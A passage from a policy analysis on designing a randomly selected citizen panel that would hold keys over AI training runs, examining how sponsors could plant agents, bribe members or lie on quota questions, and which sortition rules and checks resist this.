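It is hard to see how anyone could recruit 167,000 people in secret. The protection is weaker if fewer people accept, since a sponsor would need only about 42,000 agents at an acceptance rate of 1%. It is also weaker in a small population. In a city of 500,000 adults where 4% accept, 1,667 agents would be enough, and a large local employer might have that many staff.

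If people may apply without an invitation, the sponsor's agents can skip the first lottery and all enter the pool. The number of agents needed to win one seat on average is then the size of the pool divided by the number of seats. For 12 seats and a pool of 1,200, that is 100 agents.

| Size of pool | Agents needed if people must be invited | Agents needed if anyone may apply |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 167,000 | 25 |
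| 1,200 | 167,000 | 100 |
| 12,000 | 167,000 | 1,000 |

With open applications, a fixed number of agents makes up a smaller share of the pool as more honest people apply, so organisers could make infiltration harder by advertising widely. But the sponsor could respond by sending more agents, and a government might be able to send 1,000.

With 100 agents in a pool of 1,200, the sponsor gets one seat on average. It has about a 65% chance of getting at least one, and sometimes gets two or three. Four seats would be enough to block every training run. To get four on average, the sponsor would need 400 agents in that open pool, or about 667,000 in the population if organisers accepted only people they had invited.

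### Public bodies that accept applications

Michigan and Colorado combine open applications with a lottery to choose the citizens who redraw their electoral districts. Political parties benefit from controlling those districts, so the two states had to consider that some applicants might be working for a party.

About 9,300 people applied for the 13 seats on Michigan's redistricting commission, or roughly 715 for each seat, according to Deadline Detroit's *Independents who could redraw Michigan political districts may not be so independent*. The state also mails applications to at least 10,000 randomly chosen voters. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*, half the places in each semi-final pool go to people who answered those mailings, if enough of them qualify. A similar rule for keyholders would halve the number of seats a sponsor could expect to win by having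 agents apply openly. If a 12-seat panel reserved six seats for people invited at random, a sponsor with 100 agents among 1,200 open applicants could expect an average of half a seat instead of one.

Michigan's check on party ties is weaker. Applicants state under oath whether they support one of the two main parties or neither, and officials reject unqualified applicants "based solely on the information contained in the applications". Deadline Detroit reports that The Detroit News checked donation records and found that some semi-finalists who had declared no affiliation had given money to candidates on only one side. People can donate this way and still think of themselves as independent, so the donations don't show that these semi-finalists were planted agents. But a planted agent who lied on the form would also have passed the official check.

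The constitution also bars anyone who in the past six years has been a candidate for partisan office, a party officer, a lobbyist or a politician's paid consultant, along with their spouses, parents and children. The Michigan Republican Party and some citizens challenged the eligibility rules in court and lost, Courthouse News reports.

Colorado looks further into the pasts of applicants to its two commissions, each with four Democrats, four Republicans and four unaffiliated voters (Colorado Public Radio, *Are You A Nerd For Politics And Geography?*, 2020). Commissioners must have kept the same party status for at least five years and voted in the previous two general elections (Brennan Center, 2019). A sponsor would therefore have had to prepare its agents before most people knew the commissions would exist.

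Colorado also publishes every application, and legislative staff check that applicants meet the minimum requirements, according to a ballot guide from the state's General Assembly. A lottery then picks 300 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 450 unaffiliated applicants, as Common Cause's *Colorado Redistricting Commission Selection Process* sets out. Three retired judges, no more than one from any one party, narrow the field by unanimous decision.

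For a keyholder panel, the most useful idea in Colorado's rules is to rely on records that were made before anyone had a reason to falsify them. Organisers could look up past employment, company directorships and registered lobbying for AI firms. They should not copy the voting requirement, which would exclude people who seldom vote, a group already scarce among volunteers.

### The people who hold the internet's root key

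Volunteers already hold keys on behalf of the public. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and a master key lets computers check that nobody has forged the answers. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages this key, spreads control of it among outsiders called trusted community representatives. Fourteen of them help unlock the key at ceremonies, and seven hold cards that would help restore it after a disaster. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 21, along with 12 backups.

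None of the Trusted Community Representatives got the role by lot. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* invites anyone interested to submit a statement. IANA keeps the statements on file and, when a vacancy arises, compares them with its criteria, including integrity, sound judgement and knowledge of the system. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* also describes background checks, which representatives must renew, and excludes people from the three organisations closest to the management of the root. The work is unpaid, although IANA offers help with travel.

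IANA chooses applicants on merit, so a sponsor with one well-qualified engineer might have a better chance of planting an agent there than a sponsor with thousands of ordinary people in a national draw. But IANA recruits from a technical community in which applicants have reputations, a safeguard that a lottery among strangers lacks.

The root-key holders also have much less discretion than keyholders over AI computing power would have. They help to activate the equipment, watch the ceremony and confirm that the staff followed the procedure. A sponsor would gain little from planting one of them, so the scheme's operation since 2010 is weak evidence that an application process could protect a panel that decides which AI systems companies may train. The scheme's renewed background checks and ban on insiders would still be worth copying.

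### Tampering with the list or the draw

Admitting only invited people to a keyholder panel avoids the problem of open applications, but a sponsor might still find a way around the lottery. Adding invented names to the population list would achieve little. A corrupt official who added 1,000 to a register of 50 million would expect fewer than one of them to receive a letter.

Changing the results of the draw is far more efficient. An official who replaced 100 of the 30,000 selected names with those of agents would give the sponsor about one seat on average, while replacing one of the final 12 names would guarantee a seat. Organisers should therefore guard the two draws even more closely than the list.

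They could do this in three steps:

1. Before each draw, they publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry.
2. They take the starting number for the draw from an event that nobody can predict or control, such as a televised lottery held the next day.
3. Auditors from rival organisations, each with a copy of the list and the selection program, repeat the draw and confirm that they get the same names.

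It also helps to have different organizations run the two draws. In Michigan, the Secretary of State's office chose the 200 semi-finalists, and an outside accounting firm, Rehmann, drew the commissioners from them (WKAR, 2020).

Gaps in the list are a different problem, because they exclude honest people without giving a sponsor any particular advantage. Organisers of the Dublin Citizens' Assembly used the most comprehensive database of Irish households, but the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* reports that the database has gaps in thinly populated areas where many homes share a postal address.

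### Recruiters who enlist people they know

The clearest documented breach of a civic lottery happened in Ireland's national assembly. The polling company RED C recruited the assembly's members door to door. Each interviewer had to start at a random address, call at every *n*th house and choose at random among the adults available. The organisers refused direct applications, and interviewers were not allowed to recruit friends or relatives together.

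In December 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly needed to replace members who had left. RED C recruited 13 people, but one recruiter found seven of them by telephone through friends and family. All seven took part in a weekend meeting in January 2018 on how Ireland should run referendums. The assembly's secretariat discovered the problem afterwards through a random check on recruitment. The assembly announced that the seven could take no further part and that it could no longer determine the majority view on four of the questions. On one of these, 51% had voted to let people cast their ballots over several days.

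RED C's audit concluded that the breach was isolated, and the company suspended the recruiter pending a disciplinary process, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens’ Assembly members not randomly recruited*. The assembly did not allege a political motive, and a recruiter trying to fill places over Christmas had a reason to take a short cut. But the same method would have worked for someone trying to plant agents. One person chose more than half of the replacements, and nobody noticed until those members had voted.

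The damage spread to the assembly's work on abortion, which was done before the seven joined. WLR FM's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* reports that an anti-abortion group, the Pro Life Campaign, argued that the breach put a "question mark" over holding a referendum on abortion. If a keyholder panel improperly admitted even one person, a losing side could question the panel's decisions in the same way, whether or not that person's key had changed one.

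RED C's written method already called for call-centre staff to telephone recruits and confirm that interviewers had found them properly. A keyholder panel should have a separate organisation make these checks and finish them before anyone receives a key. Because the panel would have only 12 members, that organisation could check all of them instead of a sample. It would ask each person who had first contacted them, when and how, then compare the answers with the record of the draw. If recruiters may visit only people the lottery has named, the name of a friend they recruited instead will not match the record.

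### Letters that reach the wrong person

Most recipients don't want their invitations, and in the running example they leave 28,800 of the 30,000 letters unused. If anyone holding a letter could register with it, a sponsor who collected 100 unused letters for its agents would expect to get almost one seat. Involve warns that recruiters need a robust way of choosing households and individuals, partly to stop people passing invitations on.

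Some organisers deliberately leave the choice to the household. The Dublin assembly posted invitations to 14,000 homes and asked each to nominate one adult. This is convenient when organisers have addresses but no names, though it makes infiltration easier. If the average household has two adults and an agent can always secure the nomination, an agent's chance of getting into the pool doubles. The number of agents needed for one expected seat falls from about 167,000 to about 83,000. That is still very many, so letters to households are a smaller weakness than letters that anyone can use.

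The safeguard is to address each letter to a named person and check that person's identity before the final draw and again when handing over a key. A sponsor could then no longer plant an agent by buying someone else's letter, and would have to buy the cooperation of the person named on it.

Identity checks cannot stop a sponsor from buying the cooperation of someone who was invited, because the person who turns up is the one the lottery chose. But if organisers keep the names secret, the sponsor would have to advertise, or ask around widely, to reach some of the 30,000 people invited from 50 million adults. Many of those who heard the offer would have no reason to keep quiet about it. Organisers would be more likely to hear of it if they allowed only a few weeks for replies and paid a reward for evidence of such an offer.

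### Invented applicants

If organisers accept whatever name and address people type into an online form, one person could also register 100 times under different names. In a pool of 1,200, those entries would have the same chance of winning a seat as 100 real agents. The sponsor would need a real person with convincing documents only after one of the invented names had won.

Printing a single-use code on each letter would prevent mass registration, because a sponsor would need a separate letter for every false entry. The code does not prove who typed it in, so organisers should also ask the people they draw to show an official identity document in person. Someone independent of the registration staff should check the document against the original list of names.

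Organisers could save money by running this check only on the winners and redrawing any seat whose winner fails. That works if false entries are rare, but if a sponsor has flooded the pool with them, winners will keep failing, and organisers should cancel the draw and start again. They also need to check any personal details that affect a volunteer's chance of selection, because a sponsor can give a false identity whatever age or occupation it likes.

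### Approaches to members after the draw

A sponsor may decide that planting agents in the lottery pool is not worth the effort, because it can wait until the panel is drawn and then try to persuade, bribe or threaten the 12 members.

In a murder trial in Washington, D.C., juror Jovanda Blackson denied knowing either of the defendants, although she had known one of them since primary school. According to ABA Journal's *Rogue Jurors*, prosecutors said that she recognised him in court and later conspired with his wife to secure an acquittal or prevent a verdict. The jury could not agree, and both men were convicted at a second trial. Other jurors had suspected Blackson, but the authorities learned the truth only because a prison informant told them. She was sentenced to six and a half years.

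Michigan tries to shield its redistricting commissioners from outsiders by making contact public. Commissioners and their staff may not discuss redistricting privately with members of the public, but they may receive information in writing or at a public event announced in advance. They may not accept any gift worth more than $20 that could influence their work, and a commissioner cannot hold partisan elected office in the state for five years after appointment. An equivalent rule would ban keyholders from taking money, shares or jobs from AI companies during their term and for several years afterward. Otherwise, a company could bribe a keyholder with the promise of a later job, which would leave no trace during the term.

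Keeping members' names secret would also make it harder for a sponsor to approach them. The keyholder panel couldn't then hold open meetings like those of Michigan's commission, but it could publish every written submission from a developer or campaigner. Its staff would still know who the members were, so a sponsor could approach the staff instead. Few people should have the full list, and each should know that investigators can trace a leak.

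Members should also have an easy and confidential way to report approaches. A sponsor would need to bribe four members to block every training run. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 50% chance of reporting an offer. The sponsor would then have about a 6% chance of making four offers without being reported. Blackson's accomplice had to risk being reported only once, because one corrupt juror can be enough to prevent a verdict.

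### Whether questioning would expose an agent

Organisers could interview volunteers and ask whether they are working for anyone. The closest evidence on how well this might work comes from the questioning of prospective jurors before a trial, which American lawyers call voir dire. Lawyers and judges use it to find people who cannot be impartial, some of whom want to serve.

Jurors often fail to disclose relevant facts. Seltzer, Venuti and Lopes (1991), in *Juror Honesty During the Voir Dire*, observed the questioning in 31 criminal trials in Washington, D.C., and later interviewed 190 jurors. About 25% reported a crime against themselves or a relative that they had not mentioned in court, and almost 30% reported knowing a police officer they had not mentioned. These figures may overstate the concealment, because the interviews took place at least a year after the questioning and some of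 the crimes and acquaintances could have been new. The jurors may also have forgotten, misunderstood the question or been too shy to answer.

Opinions are easier to hide than facts. *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014) compares two groups who had heard about the same local criminal case. In an anonymous telephone survey, 57% said they thought the defendant was guilty, but only 22% of prospective jurors questioned in court said so. If the two groups really held the same views, about three in five of the jurors who thought the defendant guilty did not admit it. Most of them were probably trying to answer as a good juror should, and had no plan to influence the verdict.

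Death-penalty cases come closer to the problem of planted agents, because people with strong views know that an honest answer may keep them off the jury. Rogers and colleagues (2020) gave people questions from real jury questionnaires and separately asked for their actual views under a guarantee of anonymity. According to a jury consultant writing on JD Supra, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty were willing to change their answers to get a seat, and only 17.3% of supporters and 11.9% of opponents would have been entirely honest. The participants were imagining a trial and risked no penalty for lying, so the figures are a poor guide to how many real jurors lie, but they suggest that untrained people can tell which answers will get them a seat.

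Better questions help somewhat. The consultant advises avoiding questions that reveal the right answer. "Could you judge each application on its merits?" would be useless for a keyholder panel, since everyone would say yes. Interviewers could instead ask what proportion of large training runs should go ahead, or show volunteers a sample application and ask what they would want to know about it. *Perspectives of juror-eligible adults* (2022) tested a questionnaire built to detect hidden attitudes to the death penalty. One of its scales was moderately effective at identifying opponents who denied their views.

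Questioning people in private also helps. Gregory Mize, a judge in Washington, D.C., began interviewing prospective jurors individually, including the 28% who had answered none of the questions in open court. ABA Journal reports that in 27 of 30 trials, these interviews led him to remove one to four more people. In one trial, the defendant's fiancée had said nothing in open court. But most of the people Mize removed had been embarrassed, confused or afraid to speak, and they told the truth when asked in private, which a trained agent would not do.

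Checking records is more promising because it does not depend on people telling the truth. Daniel Conley, a district attorney in Massachusetts, began checking jurors' criminal records after a murder case fell apart because at least four jurors had lied about theirs. He often found discrepancies at first, but fewer later, as people who knew about the checks dropped out before the trial. This is one prosecutor's account, but it suggests that record checks can deter dishonest jurors with little effort. However, a careful sponsor would choose agents with nothing suspicious in their records.

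None of this research measures how many jurors are agents for somebody else. Philip Anthony, a jury consultant, told the ABA Journal that 15% to 18% of people summoned are biased and actively want to influence a trial. The article does not explain how he reached this estimate, and other experts in it consider such jurors rare. Even if he is right, people can want to influence a trial without working for a sponsor.

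### How many honest people a screen would reject

Even a fairly accurate screen rejects many honest people when agents are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A lie detector set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 honest employees, or 16% of them. This assumes the test would rate a random liar as more suspicious than a random honest person 90% of the time. The Council thought real polygraph tests were highly unlikely to be that accurate in screening, and knew of no alternative that had proved more accurate.

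Suppose organisers apply a screen this accurate to 1,200 volunteers, ten of whom are planted agents. The screen finds eight of the agents, but it also rejects 16% of the 1,190 honest volunteers, which is about 190 people, or 24 for every agent found. The chance that at least one agent gets a seat falls from about 10% to 2.4%.

The result depends heavily on how many agents are in the pool.

| Agents in a pool of 1,200 | Agents found | Honest volunteers rejected | Honest volunteers rejected per agent found |
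|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 on average | 192 | 240 |
| 10 | 8 | 190 | 24 |
| 100 | 80 | 176 | 2.2 |

An honest lottery keeps the number of agents in the pool low, so a screen would find very few of them and most of the people it rejected would be innocent. A sponsor would need almost 17,000 agents in the population to get even ten into an invited pool. With open applications, a pool could plausibly contain 100 agents, which would make the screen much more useful.

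Organisers can avoid rejecting most of these honest people by screening after the final draw. They would draw 12 names, reject anyone the screen flagged and draw replacements until they had 12 who passed. An agent would be just as likely to end up on the panel as if they had screened the whole pool, because in both cases every member comes at random from people who would pass. But they would reject only about two honest people for each panel, instead of 190. With so few to check, they could also investigate those two properly and clear some of them.

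Screening gives power to whoever does it. An official allowed to reject people on suspicion could remove members with inconvenient opinions, and an agent's sponsor might find that official easier to corrupt than the lottery. Screening for strong views would also remove honest people who admitted to them, while keeping agents who hid theirs.

Michigan lets four legislative leaders each strike up to five applicants from its semi-final pools, or 20 of the 200 in total, and then fills the seats by lot from those who remain. A similar rule for keyholders could allow five rejections for each panel of 12. At the error rates above, screening would require more than five rejections only about one time in 20. Organisers should reject people outright for documented conflicts of interest, such as a job at an AI company, and treat a suspicious interview only as a reason to investigate further.

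## Balancing the panel without rewarding false answers

Quotas can correct the imbalances that organisers know about, but only by giving some volunteers a better chance of a seat than others. Volunteers then have a reason to lie about which group they belong to. On a keyholder panel, a successful liar gets a key, rather than just the place in a discussion that an advisory assembly offers.

### Why quotas make chances unequal

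Suppose again that half of a pool of 1,200 volunteers are graduates, compared with 30% of adults. Without a quota, a panel of 12 would have six graduates on average. A quota of four graduates and eight non-graduates brings the panel close to the population. Each graduate then has a 1 in 150 chance of a seat, while each non-graduate has a 1 in 75 chance. No method of drawing the panel could meet this quota and give all 1,200 volunteers the same chance.

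Each volunteer's chance of selection is harder to control when several quotas apply at once. Older programs filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested Legacy, a widely used program of this kind, on ten real pools. In nine of them, Legacy gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, although fairer draws were possible.

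Their own method works out everybody's chances before drawing anyone:

1. The computer starts with a small collection of panels that meet every quota.
2. It assigns each panel a probability, so that the volunteers' chances come out as equal as this collection allows.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it and repeats the second step.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel using the final probabilities.

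The method needs a definition of "equal". Leximin, the version that the researchers released to organisers, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Their largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, whereas Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels.

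### How a false answer pays

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the less concerned should get two seats and the more concerned eight. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned.

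An honest volunteer from the more concerned group competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of winning one. If that person claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%. The lie also lowers the chance for each of the four honest people in the less concerned group from 50% to 40%. If the liar wins, the more concerned group gets a ninth seat.

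Nobody can check such an answer, and volunteers can easily guess that claiming to care little about the climate will improve their chances, because people who care little seldom volunteer to discuss it. A different selection rule can't remove the temptation to lie. Whenever the pool is skewed and the panel has to be balanced, people in scarce groups must have better chances, so others can gain by posing as one of them.

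When few people truly belong to a group, most answers to a screening question can be honest while most of the people who qualify are impostors. If one in 20 of the 96 volunteers who are more concerned lied, about five impostors would join the four genuine members. *Lie for a Dime* (2017) describes the same problem in four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money.

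### How Leximin can make a liar certain of a seat

Under Leximin, a person can gain far more by lying than in the climate example. Suppose organisers want half the panel to be worried about AI and half hopeful, and also want half to follow politics and half not to. To meet both targets, they must match every worried person who follows politics with a hopeful person who doesn't. If most volunteers are worried and follow politics, and nobody in the pool is hopeful and doesn't follow politics, the largest group in the pool can't get a single seat.

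If one member of a group that otherwise has no chance of a seat falsely claims to be hopeful and uninterested, the others can be seated, but only on panels that include the liar. Leximin first raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, so it puts the liar on every panel.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the pool is. It can also happen under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of everyone's chances. In the worst case, several liars can each secure a seat if they make up less than half the panel. On a panel of 12, up to five liars could do so, and four are enough to block every training run.

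The proof uses a pool constructed to expose the weakness, but the weakness also appears in data from eight real pools. The researchers imagined a volunteer who gave the scarcest answer to every question. In the two pools they present in detail, this person could gain a great deal under Leximin and Nash, even after the researchers copied each pool until it had 100 volunteers per seat, as in the running example. They tested versions of the rules that meet quotas on average instead of exactly, and expect roughly the same results with exact quotas.

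Such a lie would undo much of the lottery's protection against planted agents. If invited agents could guarantee their own selection, a sponsor would need about 1,667 agents to expect one seat, instead of 167,000.

### What a larger pool changes

Suppose ten times as many people volunteer for the climate panel, in the same proportions. An honest volunteer from the larger group then has a 0.8% chance of a seat, and a liar has a 4.9% chance. The gain from lying falls from 32 percentage points to four.

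However, the larger pool probably contains more liars too. If one volunteer in 100 still lies, there are now ten liars, who together can expect 0.4 of a seat, the same as the single liar in the original pool. A larger pool therefore helps against a fixed number of liars, but not against a movement whose members accept invitations in proportion to the number sent.

Even the protection against a lone liar depends on the selection rule. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues studied a family of rules that penalise very high chances of selection. The strictest one makes the highest chance as low as possible. If the pool contains enough people of the types needed to fill the panel, the limit on a liar's gain under this rule falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, so ten times as many volunteers cut the limit to a tenth. A milder rule penalises the squares of the differences from an equal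 chance. Its limit falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the pool's size, so the same increase cuts it to about a third. In each of the eight real pools, both rules gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection, which is a serious fault.

### Rules that avoid very high and very low chances

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a rule called Goldilocks that tries to avoid both extremes. It chooses the draw with the lowest score on this formula:

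score = highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If everyone has the same chance, the score is 2. The average chance in the running example is 1%. If the highest chance among the volunteers were 4% and the lowest were 0.5%, the score would be 4 + 2 = 6.

Goldilocks also limits what liars can gain by working together. Suppose *c* people in a pool of *n* coordinate their false answers, and every combination of traits in the pool has plenty of members. Under Goldilocks, a liar's chance of selection can rise by at most an amount proportional to √*c* / *n*, while under Leximin the rise can be proportional to *c* / *n*. For 100 liars, √*c* is 10. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they show how the possible gain grows with the number of liars but don't give anyone's actual chance.

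The guarantee is much weaker for the total number of seats liars take. The limit on that total is roughly the limit for one liar times the number of liars, or *c*√*c* / *n*. If liars remain a fixed share of the pool, this limit rises as the pool grows, so Goldilocks guarantees little against a large movement.

When a quota reserves a seat for a group with very few volunteers, no selection rule can keep their chances of being picked low. If one of the 12 seats must go to someone from a group with five volunteers, those five have an average chance of at least 20%.

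Baharav and Flanigan tested Goldilocks on nine real pools of volunteers. In seven, the highest and lowest chances of selection it gave any volunteer were both within 10% of the best that any rule could achieve. In one of the other two, the highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times under Leximin. But in four of the nine, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat whatever rule the organisers used.

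*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) introduces a newer rule, MaxEntropy, which is easier to explain. It gives every valid panel the same probability. For a keyholder panel, this is equivalent to drawing 12 names at random, and redrawing all 12 until they meet the quotas. That could take impossibly long, so the program speeds it up by counting valid panels. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy resists false answers as well as any rule can, under assumptions like those of Flanigan, Liang and colleagues but with exact quotas.

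MaxEntropy could draw a panel from 78 of the 86 real pools in the data. All the failures involved at least eight traits. The table compares the rules on 47 pools.

| Rule | Lowest chance in a pool (average) | Highest chance in a pool (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |

MaxEntropy gives the worst-placed volunteers a smaller chance of a seat than Leximin or Goldilocks does. The right-hand column is more worrying for a keyholder panel, because under every rule someone was certain or almost certain of a seat in at least half of the pools. Tight quotas therefore seem to matter more than the choice of rule.

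Organisers of a keyholder panel should set few quotas, make them wide and calculate each volunteer's chance of selection before the draw. If anyone's chance is above, say, 5%, the organisers could widen the quota responsible. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* describes a way to set a minimum and maximum chance for every volunteer in advance, although stricter limits make the panel fit its quotas less closely.

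### What organisers use now

The software that organisers use does not yet include every method from this research. The Sortition Foundation's package *sortition-algorithms* offers Leximin, Nash, Legacy, Diversimax and Maximin, a simpler version of Leximin that raises only the lowest chance of selection. It does not list Goldilocks, which some assemblies have used, according to de Azevedo and Gölz. In Australia, the newDemocracy Foundation's *Stratified Random Selection Tool* offers Maximin and a "Simple" method that is faster but less fair to individuals. De Azevedo and Gölz have released MaxEntropy as open-source code and are adding it to Panelot, a free website for selecting assemblies.

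For a keyholder panel, MaxEntropy or Goldilocks would be safer than Leximin. MaxEntropy has the stronger proof and leaves organisers less discretion, and it should run easily with only a few quotas. On one real pool of 250 people, with 20 seats and six traits, the preparatory counting took about six seconds. Diversimax would be a poor choice because it picks the most diverse panel it can find, with no randomness, so anyone who knew the pool could work out who would get the keys.

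### Drawing the panel in public

Most people cannot check a selection program, but they can watch a draw. In 2023 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a citizens' assembly on food policy. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) reports that 2,220 of the 19,327 people invited volunteered. A program put together 1,000 possible assemblies of 160 people that all met the quotas, and numbered them 000 to 999. The Bundestag's president, Bärbel Bas, drew number 187 while volunteers followed live.

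If organisers publish such a list of 1,000 keyholder panels beforehand, volunteers can count the panels that include them and divide by 1,000 to get their chance of selection. The panels would have 12,000 places in total, so each of the 1,200 volunteers would appear on ten panels on average. To keep members' names secret, organisers could identify people by code numbers that only the volunteers themselves would recognise.

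The list would also expose some kinds of tampering. If an official put an accomplice on 300 of the 1,000 panels, anyone could see the same code 300 times and demand an explanation. Tight quotas would give the official an innocent excuse, which is another reason to keep them wide. A public draw cannot reveal whether people told the truth when they registered.

The counts vary randomly if the program fills the list by drawing panels independently, as it would with MaxEntropy. A volunteer with a 1% chance would usually appear on 4 to 16 of 1,000 panels. With 10,000 panels, the count would usually be between 80 and 120, proportionally closer to the expected 100, and the draw would need only one more digit. Baharav and Flanigan found that a different method of preparing the list kept the highest and lowest chances under Goldilocks almost unchanged with just 1,000 panels.

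### What quotas on age and region do to a committed minority

Members of a committed minority don't have to lie if they come from every part of society. The group in the running example supplies 240 of 1,428 volunteers, or 16.8%, and can expect two of the 12 seats. Quotas on age and region don't change that expectation if the group makes up 16.8% of the volunteers in every age band and region. The quotas set how many seats go to young people or northerners, but the group's share of the volunteers is the same in both categories.

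Quotas help when the group is concentrated in one place. Suppose all 240 members live in a region with a quarter of the adult population, and the quota gives that region exactly three seats. They compete there with about 297 other volunteers and can expect 1.3 seats, instead of two without the quota. They also cannot win more than three seats, one fewer than they need to block a training run.

Quotas can also slightly increase the committed minority's share of seats. Suppose people under 35 are a quarter of adults, and 80% of the minority accept whatever their age. Among everyone else, 2% of people under 35 and 4.7% of older people accept, which keeps their overall rate at 4%. The minority then makes up 29% of the younger volunteers and 15% of the older ones. Reserving three seats for people under 35 raises its expected total from 2.0 seats to 2.2, because the quota moves seats to the age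 band where other people refuse most often and the minority is a larger share of the volunteers.

Demographic quotas are still worth keeping despite this small drawback, because they prevent a panel made up mostly of older graduates. Age and region are good traits to use because the population register already records them, so volunteers have no opportunity to lie. Education is harder to verify. Volunteers without degrees are scarce, and a graduate can pass as one by not mentioning a degree.

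Twelve seats also leave little room for extra quotas. A group that makes up 5% of the population should have 0.6 of a seat, so a quota must give it either one seat, which is too many, or none. *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) gives an example in which accurately sampling every combination of traits would require 925,000 people.

### Whether to set quotas on opinions about AI

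Organisers of advisory assemblies sometimes balance opinions. The 2017 assembly on Brexit had quotas for how members had voted in the referendum, 52% for leaving the EU and 48% for remaining. Germany's food assembly had a quota for attitudes to vegan and vegetarian food, and the Bundestag's *Random sampling* explains that volunteers answered a question about the topic when they registered. Involve's standard for citizens' assemblies, *3. Representative*, lists selection by attitude as desirable "where relevant".

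An opinion quota could help a keyholder panel too, because its pool may well lean towards caution and quotas on age or region would not correct this. If volunteers answered honestly, the quota would also reduce a committed minority's expected share of seats. Suppose 40% of the public is hopeful about AI and 60% is wary, so organisers reserve five seats for hopeful people and seven for wary ones. The 240 members of the group that rejects every training run are all wary. Of the other 1,188 volunteers, 238 are hopeful and 950 are wary.

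| What the group's 240 members do | Seats the group can expect |
|---|---|
| No opinion quota | 2.0 |
| Quota, all answer honestly | 1.4 |
| Quota, 50 claim to be hopeful | 2.0 |
| Quota, all claim to be hopeful | 2.5 |

The quota stops helping once about a fifth of the group lies. If the whole group lies, it takes half of the seats reserved for hopeful people, and the quota makes the panel easier to capture.

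How many people would lie is hard to predict. According to Baharav and Flanigan, assembly organisers say that people who misreport usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group and seem to act alone. They add that this could change if sortition becomes more important in politics. A movement that wanted keys could tell its supporters which answers to give.

Small rewards are enough to make some people lie. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 2,275 people whether they had recently had a flu vaccination. Some were offered $5, $10 or $20 to take part in a study, and their answer determined whether they were eligible. A comparison group had nothing to gain by lying. CHIBE's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that payment caused deception but larger payments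 did not cause more of it. The experiment can't show what people would do for a key, but it suggests that organisers should not assume people will answer honestly just because the reward is small.

Organisers could make lying harder by asking about several opinions and announcing the quotas only after registration closes. Volunteers could still guess that people hopeful about AI were scarce, and they would know after the first panel. Opinion quotas also require reliable figures for the whole population. The Brexit assembly was able to use the referendum result. No country has held an equivalent vote on AI, so organisers would have to rely on surveys, and disputed survey figures could determine who got the keys.

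Existing records offer little way round the problem because few of them show what a person thinks about AI. Checking against records can also remove honest people. When researchers matched online poll respondents to voter files to remove fake ones, the polls became less accurate because they lost valid answers, according to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026).

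A keyholder panel should not have quotas on opinions about AI, because people could lie about their opinions to win a seat. An advisory assembly can reasonably take that risk, because its members have less to gain from lying and a government still reviews their advice. Organisers of a keyholder panel should instead survey the pool anonymously and not use the answers to select members. If the survey showed that the pool leaned strongly one way, organisers could reword the invitation, try harder to recruit people who had not replied, or choose a number of seats and a threshold that would be harder for a one-sided pool to exploit.

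## Choosing the number of seats and the number of keys needed

In the running example, the committed minority makes up 16.8% of the pool, so it will win two of the 12 seats on average. It will sometimes win four by chance, which is enough to block every training run. The designer can make that less likely by changing the number of seats, the threshold or both.

### The chance of winning a given number of seats

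When the pool is much larger than the panel, every seat has nearly the same chance of going to the group. That chance is the group's pool share, *q*, which depends on the group's size and on how much more often its members accept. On a panel of *n* seats, the chance that the group wins exactly *j* of them is:

C(*n*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

In the binomial formula, C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* seats from *n*. There are 66 ways to pick two seats from 12, so the chance of exactly two seats is 66 × 0.168² × 0.832¹⁰, or 29.6%. To get the chance of at least four seats, the designer adds up the chances of exactly four, exactly five and so on up to 12.

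The group has an 87.2% chance of winning three seats or fewer, so its chance of blocking capture, which takes four seats, is 12.8%. Its chance of authorising capture, which takes nine, is about 1 in 70,000. If 30% of everyone else invited accepted, the group would make up 2.6% of the pool and its chance of blocking capture would fall to about 0.02%.

The 12.8% comes from a stress test in which 80% of the group accept. If 20% accepted, the group's share of the pool would be 4.8% and the chance of blocking capture 0.2%. If 43% accepted, the share would be 9.8% and the chance 2.4%.

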